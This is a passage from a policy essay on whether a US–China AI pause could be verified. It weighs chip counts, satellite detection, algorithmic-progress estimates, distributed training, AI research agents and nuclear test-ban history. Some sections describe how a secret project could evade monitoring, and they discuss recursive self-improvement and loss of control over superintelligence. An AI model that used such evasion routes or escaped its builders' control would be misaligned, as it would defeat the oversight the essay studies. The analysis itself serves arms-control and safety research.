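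Export controls could make estimates of China's chip total less accurate and still leave fewer chips uncounted. As an illustration, if China had bought 10 million H100-equivalents without controls, and outsiders could count them to within 5%, they might miss 500,000. If controls kept the total to 2 million but the error rose to 20%, they might miss 400,000. The number missed matters more than the percentage because a cheater needs a certain number of chips, whatever the national total.

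A chip factory is also much harder to hide than the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think a factory for frontier AI chips is too large and complex to build in secret today, and they expect this to remain true for some years. If smaller clusters became dangerous, simpler factories might be enough to supply them, but these factories would still be easier to find than the clusters. The most advanced factories need ASML's lithography machines, and foreign suppliers of other equipment know what they have sold to China.

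But even when analysts can see a factory, they can't be sure how many chips it makes. Suppose a plant processes 10,000 silicon wafers a month, and each wafer has room for 70 large processors. If 30% of the processors work, the plant produces 210,000 a month, and if 60% work, it produces 420,000. The building and its machines would look the same either way. Analysts could narrow the range by taking apart finished chips or talking to former employees. A shortage of memory might also limit the number of finished chips, however many processors work.

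Factories outside China are easier to monitor. When a Chinese company has its chips made in Taiwan, the manufacturer has records of it, and the November rule gives certain chip designers fewer ways to show that their products don't need a license. Outsiders can watch the factories inside China but can't follow each chip to a data center. The chip-tracking system that Koopmanschap and Barten consider sufficient would halt production at any factory whose chips couldn't be followed this way, but only Beijing could order such a halt in China.

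## How much dangerous research could be done without a large cluster

Watching large data centers would probably catch a Chinese company that trained a new frontier model the way companies do today, with tens of thousands of chips in one place. But it would miss much of the research that leads to such models. A better count of China's chips wouldn't help much either, because this research may need only a few hundred of them.

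Four activities could advance AI without a large cluster at a single site:

| Activity | Chips needed | What outsiders might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Small experiments on new methods | From a single server to a few hundred | Papers, hiring, leaks |
| Further training of an existing model | Often far fewer than the original training | The improved model, if the developer releases it |
| One training run spread over many sites | At least as many as at one site | Chip purchases, data traffic between the sites |
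| AI agents doing research | Enough to run the agents and their experiments | Very little until results appear |

### Small experiments and further training

The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, came out of a small experiment. In 2017 researchers at Google trained their largest version for three and a half days on one machine with eight chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites an estimate that the design cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, a gain that would ordinarily take about two years. The paper treats such jumps as a concern partly because governments would have little warning of them.

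Further training starts from a finished model, which may be one that anyone can download. Developers have used further training to produce reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites an estimate that early reasoning models did as well on some science and mathematics tests as if they had been trained with about 10 times as much compute. On the draft treaty's assumptions, 100 H100s would reach the treaty's limit for further training in 12 days.

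Distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, also saves compute. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of a larger model's abilities and needed 3% of the compute. Distillation gives more people access to existing capabilities but doesn't by itself produce new ones, so it would matter most if dangerous models already existed when a pause began.

### Three estimates of algorithmic progress

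The compute needed to reach a given capability falls over time. Researchers call this "algorithmic progress," although better training data also contributes to it. The most cited estimate, from a 2024 paper by Ho and others, is that the requirement falls by a factor of three each year. The draft treaty relies on this figure. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three similar estimates, which imply that the requirement halves every six to eight months.

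Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got a central estimate of six times a year. They combined the results of 38 tests into one capability score for each of 179 models, and assumed that

capability = *k* × log(training compute) + *b*

where *k* is the benefit of more compute and *b* is the quality of the methods. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The average value of *k* was 0.168, so the compute needed for the same score fell each year by a factor of

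e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The weak point is *k*, which comes from only three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. The Llama 2 models alone imply a factor of four, and the Llama 3.1 models imply 20. Allowing for statistical error, the range is 1 (no progress) to 50.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (MIRI, 2025) gives the highest estimate, 16 to 60 times a year. Its author, Aaron Scher, also worked on the draft treaty. For each of several capability levels, he measured how quickly the least compute any model had used to reach it fell between 2023 and 2025. The median across levels was 16 times a year, and an average weighted by his own judgment was about 60.

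Results for individual levels ranged from about 2 to 30,000. One reader of the full post thought this range showed that the method was unreliable, and that two models that had used unusually large amounts of compute had skewed the results. Scher repeated the analysis without those models and still got 16 and 44. The reader accepted this and agreed that a threefold yearly rate was too low for catching up. Both thought newer models might score higher partly because developers had trained them to do well on tests. Scher forecast a factor of 20 for the following year, with an 80% chance that the true figure would be between 2 and 200.

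The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The 2024 paper covers 2012 to 2023 and leaves out further training, while Scher's period includes the first reasoning models. He also measured catching up, which is easier than going first because a follower knows the result is possible and can learn from the leader's model. But much of the disagreement comes from poor data, since companies often keep their training compute secret. The Epoch AI essay gives a guess of 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that the rate is between 2 and 50.

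### From 100,000 chips to 10,000

Suppose that training a dangerous model takes 100,000 H100-equivalents today, and that the requirement falls by a factor *g* each year. Then

years until *N* chips are enough = log(100,000 ÷ *N*) ÷ log(*g*)

| Fall in compute each year | 10,000 chips | 1,000 chips | 100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
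| 16 times | 0.8 years | 1.7 years | 2.5 years |
| 60 times | 0.6 years | 1.1 years | 1.7 years |

The first column matters most, because a cluster of 10,000 is roughly the smallest that satellite images have reliably revealed. On the two lower estimates, a project that outsiders could easily find at the start of a pause might need only a cluster of that size one to two years later.

The figures in the table are for training runs that take the same time and use the same kind of chip. A patient developer could use fewer chips for longer. For example, 10,000 chips would need 30 months to do what 100,000 do in three. More efficient chips would need a smaller building and less power.

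The two bottom rows apply only to capabilities that some model has already reached. If a pause began before anyone had built the dangerous model, a secret project would have no such model to copy, and one of the lower rates would be a better guide.

The table also assumes that better methods help small projects as much as large ones, but there is evidence against this. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for the 2024 paper's estimate that efficiency improved 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. They removed modern improvements from a small transformer one by one and measured how much more compute it needed. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 10, and they estimate that others would add less than another factor of 10.

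Most of the rest seems to come from methods that help more as models grow. A transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the design it replaced at reaching an easy target, and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the gains they could explain (on a logarithmic scale) to two such changes. If they are right, the requirement should fall more slowly as the cluster gets smaller, and the step from 1,000 chips to 100 could take much longer than the table suggests.

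But their largest models had only 29 million parameters, and they extrapolated the results to training runs about 100,000 times bigger. They also didn't test improvements in data or further training, which may account for much of the recent progress and may help small projects too.

### Whether progress would continue during a pause

All the historical estimates come from years when companies were steadily spending more on computing. Gundlach and colleagues note that the compute used to train notable models grew about fourfold each year, and suggest that this growth may explain most of the measured algorithmic progress. If so, a pause that stopped the growth would also slow the decline in the compute needed to reach a given capability.

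A cap on compute alone probably wouldn't stop AI progress, though it might cut the rate by about half. Ho and colleagues estimate that leading models gained 0.55 points a year on their scale, about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, and that better methods would have added 0.3 points a year even with no increase in compute. According to the Epoch AI essay, models also improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, perhaps because developers had better data.

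A ban on research should slow it further, though Koopmanschap and Barten leave the size of the effect to future work. One reason to expect a large effect is that researchers now build on each other's published results. A secret project would have to find most improvements by itself, with fewer people and less computing power than the whole industry has today.

### Testing new methods at scale

A secret laboratory would also have to find out whether its ideas worked in large models. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, has said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Small experiments misled the field in 2020, when OpenAI researchers used them to work out how to divide compute between a bigger model and more training data. Their rule gave too little to data, and DeepMind corrected it two years later. Gundlach and colleagues estimate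 that by 2023 the correction was equivalent to having 3.7 times as much compute.

The experiments a developer runs to learn how to train a model take a lot of compute. Epoch AI has estimated that experiments and unreleased models took up most of the compute OpenAI used for research in 2024, and the final training of its released models only a small part. A developer with just enough chips for one dangerous training run might therefore never learn how to carry it out.

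This gives monitors a second chance to notice a project, when it moves from small experiments to larger ones. But the larger experiments may still be too small for satellites to detect. DeepSeek trained V3, a leading model in 2024, on 2,048 chips. A team could test ideas at that scale using only about 3 MW.

### Training across many sites

Spreading a training run over several sites could make each site harder to find, but it doesn't reduce the compute the run needs. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a 5,000-chip site that might contribute to a large joint run. Twenty such sites would hold 100,000 chips, and each site would draw about 7 MW.

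Training a model across several cities is difficult because the links between them are usually too slow for the constant exchange of results in a normal training run. Google has trained its Gemini models across several data centers, but it owns very fast links between them. Other researchers have developed methods that exchange results far less often. In 2024 the American company Prime Intellect used one of these methods to train a model with 10 billion parameters on up to 112 H100s on three continents. By the usual formula, the training took about 6 × 10²² FLOP, or 6% of the amount the draft treaty would ban.

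Chinese researchers have shown something similar. In 2025 a team that included engineers from China Mobile reported in *DiLoCoX* that it could train a model with 107 billion parameters over connections of one gigabit per second, about as fast as good home internet. This was a test of the method and did not produce a leading model. The Chinese government has announced larger projects, including a 2022 plan to connect computing hubs in eight regions, but a network can send customers' work to whichever hub has room without keeping thousands of distant chips synchronized. No leading Chinese developer seems to have documented a frontier training run spread across distant sites.

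The public record may be a poor guide to what a cheater would do, because a company with no reason to hide would rather keep its chips in one place. Scher and Thiergart expect training to spread out mainly if an agreement bans large runs. Methods that exchange less data would also leave less traffic for an intelligence agency to notice.

But each additional site would give outsiders another chance to discover the project. If they had an independent 10% chance of finding each of 20 sites, they would have an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of finding at least one. The project would still need all 100,000 chips, so a good count of China's chips would remain useful. Inspectors with access to known data centers could also restrict the connections between groups of, say, 128 chips. Each group could still run a model for customers, but the groups could not efficiently train one together.

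### AI agents as researchers

AI agents can write code, run experiments and analyze the results. A data center where they do AI research may look the same from outside as one where they do a bank's accounting, and both would be using finished models. According to the draft treaty, it is much easier to check whether someone is creating a new model than whether an existing one is doing forbidden research.

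In 2025 they thought the problem could wait, because it wasn't clear that existing models could speed up AI development much. That judgment quickly became outdated, and the employees' open letter in July 2026 was about automated AI development.

The worst case for a monitor is recursive self-improvement, with AI building better AI. This loop would accelerate if each doubling of total research effort to date more than doubled efficiency, and fade out if it less than doubled efficiency. Some published estimates are above a doubling and others are below. The Epoch AI essay leans toward the view that a shortage of compute would prevent a runaway, but still gives about a 15% chance that automated research would improve efficiency 100,000-fold in a year. After a gain that large, no compute threshold would remain useful for long.

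Agents would also weaken the argument that secret projects leak. Suppose each person on a project has a 1% chance of exposing it in a given year, independently of the others. A project with 500 people would then have less than a 1% chance (0.99⁵⁰⁰) of staying secret for a year, while one with 20 people would have an 82% chance. These numbers are only illustrative, and a carefully chosen team might be more loyal. But if agents let 20 people do the work of 500, a monitor would lose most of its potential informants.

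### Restricting research and tracking researchers

The draft treaty would ban some research and allow other work only under supervision. The banned work could include training methods designed for use outside monitored facilities. Each country would have an agency that kept in touch with researchers in related fields, explained the rules to them and punished violations.

American and Chinese officials could interview researchers who used to do the banned work, track where they work now, and place auditors in high-risk organizations. Inspectors would also check that medium-sized training runs, which the treaty would allow, used only approved methods. An unfamiliar method would be evidence of secret research, even if the run was within the limits.

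The number of people to watch depends on who counts as dangerous. The treaty paper estimates that only a few hundred of the technical staff at the top companies are critical to frontier development. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and tens of millions may have basic technical knowledge of AI. Tracking a few hundred people seems possible, but a new approach could come from someone outside that group.

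Governments have kept track of experts before by giving them other work. The International Science and Technology Center, set up in 1994, paid former Soviet nuclear scientists to do peaceful research so that they wouldn't sell their skills. Chinese AI researchers have many options that pay better than the ones those scientists had, so governments would probably have to rely more on penalties.

Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, five would protect whistleblowers and four include interviews or human intelligence, but only two would monitor researchers' employment. Scher worked on both. Most of these measures also need China's consent. The draft would let a researcher's own government supervise the interviews, so a Chinese engineer would be unlikely to reveal a state secret to Americans in one.

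### Publications, hiring and travel

Even without China's consent, outsiders can learn which methods a Chinese research team is working on, and who belongs to it, from the papers it publishes. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution used the author lists of five DeepSeek papers to trace the careers of about 200 of the company's researchers. More than half had never studied or worked outside China, so foreign researchers and employers would know little about them.

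It can also be informative when researchers suddenly stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin. An analyst could look for Chinese AI researchers who stop publishing at about the same time, especially if they also leave their employers. But many American AI companies stopped publishing their methods for commercial reasons, and Chinese companies might do the same.

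Observers could detect unusually fast gains in efficiency from the models that Chinese companies release. Ho and colleagues tested this on simulated data and could usually detect a doubling in the speed of progress within two to three months. Their method raised a false alarm in 38% of the simulations in which the speed had not changed, so they recommend treating an alarm only as a reason to investigate further. The method would miss any advance that a company kept to itself.

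Job advertisements can show that a company is building a new team, and travel records might show specialists from several cities repeatedly visiting the same remote town. Both can have innocent explanations. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, so an expert's absence from a foreign conference now means less than it once did.

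War on the Rocks points out that analysts can learn more from hiring and publications when they combine them with satellite images, power use and supply-chain records. For a large project, the combined evidence could be enough to estimate when a company planned to train its next model. A small team working in an existing laboratory might not need to hire anyone, buy new chips or use noticeably more power, so its publications might be the only one of these sources to change.

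## How much undetected cheating a pause could tolerate

Outsiders might never find a small team that broke a pause with a few hundred chips. A pause could still be worthwhile, because a race is dangerous too. People who reject AI arms control outright, as Dodge and Hochberg (2026) do in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, may see no need to weigh a pause against a race. Anyone less certain needs to ask how likely successful cheating would have to be before a race became the better choice.

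### When a pause beats a race

Let *q* be the chance that the other side cheats and succeeds before anyone finds out. On average, a pause is then worth

(1 − *q*) × value of a kept pause + *q* × value of being cheated

and it beats a race when

*q* < (value of a kept pause − value of a race) ÷ (value of a kept pause − value of being cheated)

The scale is arbitrary, since only the differences between the values matter. Here are three illustrative cases:

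| Belief | Kept pause | Race | Being cheated | Highest tolerable *q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A race is quite dangerous | 100 | 60 | 0 | 40% |
| A race is nearly as good as a pause | 100 | 90 | 0 | 10% |
| A race is quite dangerous, but being cheated is a lasting disaster | 100 | 60 | −900 | 4% |

*q* is smaller than the chance that surveillance misses a violation, because China would also have to try to cheat and the secret project would have to work. If each of these three things had a 50% chance, *q* would be 12.5%. That is low enough for a pause in the first case but too high in the other two.

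The third case favors a race only because it assumes that the United States would almost certainly win. Losing an open race could be as lasting a disaster as being cheated during a pause. If winning is worth 100 and losing −900, a race is worth 60 only if the United States has a 96% chance of winning. At 90%, the race is worth nothing, and the tolerable *q* rises from 4% to 10%. The risk of permanent Chinese dominance is therefore a reason to reject a pause only if a pause makes that outcome more likely than a race does.

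The amount of cheating a pause could tolerate depends just as much on beliefs about AI accidents. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) borrows a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which full-speed development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe and strict safety rules reduce this to about 40%. If a good outcome is worth 100, and catastrophe and being cheated are both worth 0, a race is worth 25 and a kept agreement 60. The agreement is then better than a race as long as *q* is below 58%. If the chance of catastrophe in a race is only 25%, which Gan also considers, the race is worth 75, and even a perfectly safe agreement is better only if *q* is below 25%. These chances of catastrophe are judgments, and nobody can measure them in advance.

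*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues against racing to superintelligence, but it describes a government that would race anyway. In its example, the United States is about to build superintelligence and estimates a 10% chance of losing control of it. The United States goes ahead because it estimates a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if it holds back, which it considers as bad as losing control. But if monitoring and the threat of a response cut the 20% to 5%, the United States would do better to hold back, even though it still couldn't confirm that China was complying.

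### What would deter a cheater

*q* also depends on whether the other government thinks cheating would pay. If *d* is the chance of detection in time, cheating pays when

(1 − *d*) × gain from success > *d* × penalty

If the penalty for cheating equals the gain, *d* has to pass 50% to deter it. If the penalty is three times the gain, *d* has to pass 25%, and if it is a quarter of the gain, *d* has to pass 80%. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025), international nuclear inspectors aim for about a 90% chance of detecting significant diversions of material. A 90% chance would deter any government whose gain was less than nine times the penalty.

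Anyone who believes superintelligence would bring permanent dominance has to count the gain from cheating as enormous. This belief makes Washington more afraid of cheating and could also make Beijing more tempted to cheat.

The simplest penalty is for the other side to start racing again. A government loses 40 points from a return to racing in the first case in the table, but only 10 in the second. If successful cheating would gain it 40 points, the chance of detection would have to reach 50% in the first case and 80% in the second to deter it. A government that doesn't much mind a race is therefore harder to deter. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) similarly notes that a country that breaks an agreement loses the agreement's protection from catastrophe. The paper recommends comparing agreements by how much breaking each one first would improve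 a country's chance of winning.

Weak monitoring can also tempt a government to cheat even if it would rather comply. Baker points out that if each side expects the other to get away with cheating, each has a reason to cheat first.

A penalty deters only if the cheater expects someone to impose it. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021) examined four undisputed violations, including German rearmament after the First World War and a Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk. Each lasted for years. Other governments knew that Germany was rearming and did not stop it. The United States discovered the radar in 1983, but Moscow didn't admit until 1989 that the radar broke a treaty. In Gan's model, a government that detects cheating restarts its own AI development only if recovering its position is worth the added cost and risk.

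### Why detection has to beat the breakout time

Detection helps only if

time to detect + time to decide + time for the response to work < breakout time

If the cheater has to build a new data center, outsiders may have more than a year to notice. A cheater that already has 100,000 H100s can perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about a month. Once a model exists, its owner can copy it, and destroying the data center won't remove the copies. War on the Rocks concludes that detection at that point provides "information, not a warning."

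Gan shows how the time available to detect cheating could shrink during a pause. In the model, the follower starts six months behind and would at first need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. Both countries keep adding chips, and their computing power doubles every six months, so a secret project that starts later can catch up faster. One that starts in month 24 of the pause would need only 5.74 months.

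Suppose outsiders have a 10% chance of detecting the project each month and need two months to respond. If the breakout time is 12 months, they have ten months to find it and a 65% chance of doing so. If the breakout time is 5.74 months, they have 3.74 months to find it, and the same monthly chance of detection gives them a 33% chance overall.

Gan considers cooperation workable as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from the agreement. In the main example, this condition fails at month 18.9, when the catch-up time falls below 6.89 months.

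| Assumption | How long cooperation is workable |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 months |
| Both sides do matching, verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Not workable from the start |

None of these periods is close to the five-year pause in Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a US–China agreement. It would pause frontier development in 2035, with AI at the level of top human experts, and restart it in 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the plan would spread AI development over many years, perhaps a decade, instead of a single year. Plan A's inspectors would count chips and audit data centers, so the plan assumes far more access than outsiders have in China today.

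The months in Gan's table are illustrative because they depend on assumed national payoffs. Gan also assumes that the leader's own breakout time stays fixed, and doesn't account for secrets that monitoring might expose. The finding that the time shrinks is more robust than the dates. An agreement that also limited chip purchases should make the time shrink more slowly, but outsiders would then have to verify those limits too.

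The follower could also catch up sooner if the two countries were more evenly matched. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Chip smuggling and China's own chip production could therefore make a pause harder to maintain by adding to China's computing power, even if China never broke the pause.

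### Why three methods are worth less than they seem

Combining methods raises the chance of detection. If satellites, trade records and informants each had an independent 50% chance of exposing a project in time, the chance that at least one would succeed would be

1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%

Real methods often miss the same projects. All three of these, for example, are weak against a small project that already owns its chips.

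If half of all secret projects were conspicuous and half were discreet, a method that found 80% of the conspicuous ones and 20% of the discreet ones would still find 50% on average. Three such methods together would find 99% of the conspicuous projects but only 49% of the discreet ones, or 74% overall. A cheater can choose a discreet project, so the 49% matters most for deterrence. Adding a fourth method that worked equally well on both kinds would help more than improving a satellite.

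The nuclear record somewhat supports combining methods. Baker found no known major failure by the strongest system of each of three types: those for preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, for limiting American and Soviet or Russian arms, and for banning nuclear tests. These systems relied on inspectors or an international network of sensors, so they are weak evidence about monitoring without consent. Under an earlier system for preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, inspectors concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. But in every known case, the weapons program was discovered or abandoned before it produced a weapon.

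### Three inspections or seven

American and Soviet negotiators argued for years about how much doubt they could accept in a nuclear test ban. Seismometers couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so Washington wanted inspectors to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. In August 1960 Moscow offered three inspections a year and Washington suggested 20, according to Time's chronology. In November 1961 Moscow withdrew its offer and accused the West of wanting to send "NATO spies."

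The American numbers had a partly technical basis. Dean (1963), in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, recalls that the United States wanted one inspection for every five unidentified events. That ratio was a choice about how much risk to accept. Soviet scientists expected no more than 60 unidentified events a year, which would mean 12 inspections. American scientists expected more, and Washington would have accepted a maximum of 20 inspections.

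Arthur Dean, the American negotiator, also thought that two or three inspections a year would in practice amount to one. He believed Washington would never want to use its last inspection with months left in the year, and that after the first there would be a great debate over whether it could use the others. The draft AI treaty's limit of 20 challenge inspections a year could create a milder version of this problem.

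The two sides disagreed about what Dean had offered. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, believed Dean had mentioned two to four inspections. President Kennedy replied in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963) that Dean had said eight to ten. Khrushchev answered that inspection was unnecessary in general, and that he had accepted two or three only for the sake of an agreement.

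By early 1963 the gap was between three inspections and seven. If inspectors had chosen at random among 60 events, five of which were secret tests, three inspections would have had a 23% chance of catching at least one test, and seven a 47% chance. Inspectors would have done better by choosing the most suspicious events. But this calculation does not measure how much five secret tests would have mattered.

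John F. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, wrote to Khrushchev in April that they disagreed with him about how to carry out inspections as well as how many to allow (State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963)). Khrushchev wanted to settle the number before the procedures, and they wanted the reverse. They suggested a quota covering several years, which inspectors could use more flexibly than an annual one.

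That July, Khrushchev signaled that he would accept a ban that left out underground tests. The three governments signed such a ban, the Partial Test Ban Treaty, 21 days after their talks opened in Moscow, according to ADST (2016), a collection of diplomats' recollections. The treaty avoided the dispute over inspections.

Some cheating was still possible, but Kennedy (1963) argued in *Special Message to the Senate on the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* that secret violations posed a much smaller risk than unlimited testing. He said that even undetected illegal tests could not stop American forces from surviving an attack and retaliating. In terms of the formula, he thought being cheated would do the United States little harm. If being cheated is better than a race, a pause is worth having even when *q* is 100%.

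An AI pause might not offer that reassurance. War on the Rocks points out that some nuclear agreements relied on each side accepting its vulnerability to the other, whereas the winner of an AI race might gain a durable monopoly. Whether AI resembles the nuclear case therefore depends more on how much advantage a secret lead would give than on how well satellites work.

### "Adequate" and "effective" verification

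In the 1970s, American officials asked whether verification was "adequate." The Reagan administration replaced this standard with a stricter one, "effective" verification, which emphasized on-site inspections, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue*.

*Verification: How Much Is Enough?*, a 1985 book from SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, traces the dispute over whether verification should be "adequate" or "effective" to different ideas about military power. Supporters of adequate verification thought that a small advantage made no difference when both sides had large arsenals, while supporters of effective verification thought it could still be useful. Three administrations reported that the Soviets had complied well with the SALT agreements, but Reagan's rejected the agreements on the same evidence.

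The book concludes that the only workable standard is the ability to detect militarily significant violations in time to respond. People who accept this standard could still disagree about a pause, because whether they count a small secret project as significant depends on whether they think a six-month lead would be decisive or would disappear.

This standard also does not cover most minor violations. SIPRI found that verification does little to deter governments from exploiting ambiguous wording or slightly exceeding a limit. Under an AI agreement, a company might describe a new training run as maintenance of an old model. Governments would need a way to settle such cases without treating each one as a breakout.

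Opponents of a nuclear test ban pointed out that an explosion in a large underground cavity would produce a weaker signal. This was possible, but it depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. War on the Rocks expects similar arguments about AI, and warns that some will expose real defects while others will be attempts to kill the agreement. It would help if governments decided beforehand how large a training run they had to detect, how quickly, and with what probability.

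How easily cheating can be detected also depends on what an agreement restricts. SIPRI found total bans easier to verify than numerical limits, and tests of new weapons easier to detect than weapons already deployed. Training a model is likewise easier to detect than using one. But SIPRI was too pessimistic about access. Its book called the most intrusive inspections "Utopian," and two years later the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to inspect each other's missile sites.

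### Restraint without verified compliance

Some people think the United States could slow down before it can verify what China is doing. They make three main arguments, none of which requires trusting Beijing.

The United States could first use up part of its lead. *America First*, a newsletter essay about slowing down alone, notes that coordination is needed only if China might otherwise overtake the United States. Gan's model offers some support for slowing down alone. In it, a six-month lead lasts 12 months after the leader stops, because the follower gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader's ideas and slows down as it runs out of things to copy. But the 81% comes from the model's assumptions, and nobody has measured it. If Chinese companies rely more on their own research than the model assumes, the lead would run out sooner.

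Each month of its lead that a country uses on a slowdown also leaves it less time to respond if China turns out to have a secret project. Even if the country stays ahead during the slowdown, China may later need less time to catch up. Gan found that some domestic safety rules reduced the leader's own risk of catastrophe but raised the world's, because they slowed the leader late in development, when systems were very capable and the follower could catch up. A slowdown spread over the whole period avoided concentrating the delay at that stage.

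The second argument is that small, reversible steps risk little. In June 1963 Kennedy promised that the United States would not be the first to resume atmospheric nuclear tests, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. He could have withdrawn the promise at any time. The test-ban treaty followed within two months and let either side leave on three months' notice. Kennedy told the Senate that American laboratories would stay ready to resume testing. The Institute for Progress is similarly cautious about AI, favoring early policies that concentrate on serious and irreversible harms and do little to slow the spread of existing AI.

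An earlier moratorium on nuclear tests shows both the value and the risk of such steps. It began in 1958 without agreed verification and lasted almost three years, until Moscow resumed testing in September 1961, according to CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023). Washington knew immediately that the moratorium was over, because tests in the atmosphere are easy to detect, and it resumed underground tests two weeks later. A secret AI training run might go undetected.

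Reversible steps may also achieve little. A few weeks' delay gives safety researchers only a few extra weeks, and a longer delay can't be fully reversed, because restarting a training run doesn't recover the lost time. If both countries keep adding chips during the pause so that they can resume quickly, a cheater can also use those chips to advance faster.

The third argument is that unsafe AI would harm the country that built it. *The Manhattan Trap* points out that the usual reason for racing is that superintelligence could defeat any army. If so, losing control of it would be catastrophic for its builder. Winning so decisively would probably also require very rapid progress, leaving little time to develop ways to control the system. Even if the builder kept control, the few people in charge could use the system to seize power at home.

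The paper therefore compares the race to a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if it expects the other to do the same. The payoffs in its example are 10 each if both hold back and 1 each if both race. If only one side races, that side gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, the formula for *q* puts the tolerable chance of being cheated at (10 − 1) ÷ (10 − 0), or 90%. These payoffs are meant only to show the order of preferences, so the 90% isn't an estimate.

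But each side still does better to race if it expects the other to race, so each needs some evidence that the other is holding back. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that promises alone are unlikely to provide enough confidence when a country's survival is at stake, and proposes verification to provide it. The argument also depends on whether each government believes its own engineers could control superintelligence. If Beijing were confident that its engineers could, it might value racing alone at 12 instead of 2. It would then prefer to race even if it were sure that the United States was holding back, and only the prospect of detection and a penalty would give it a reason to comply.
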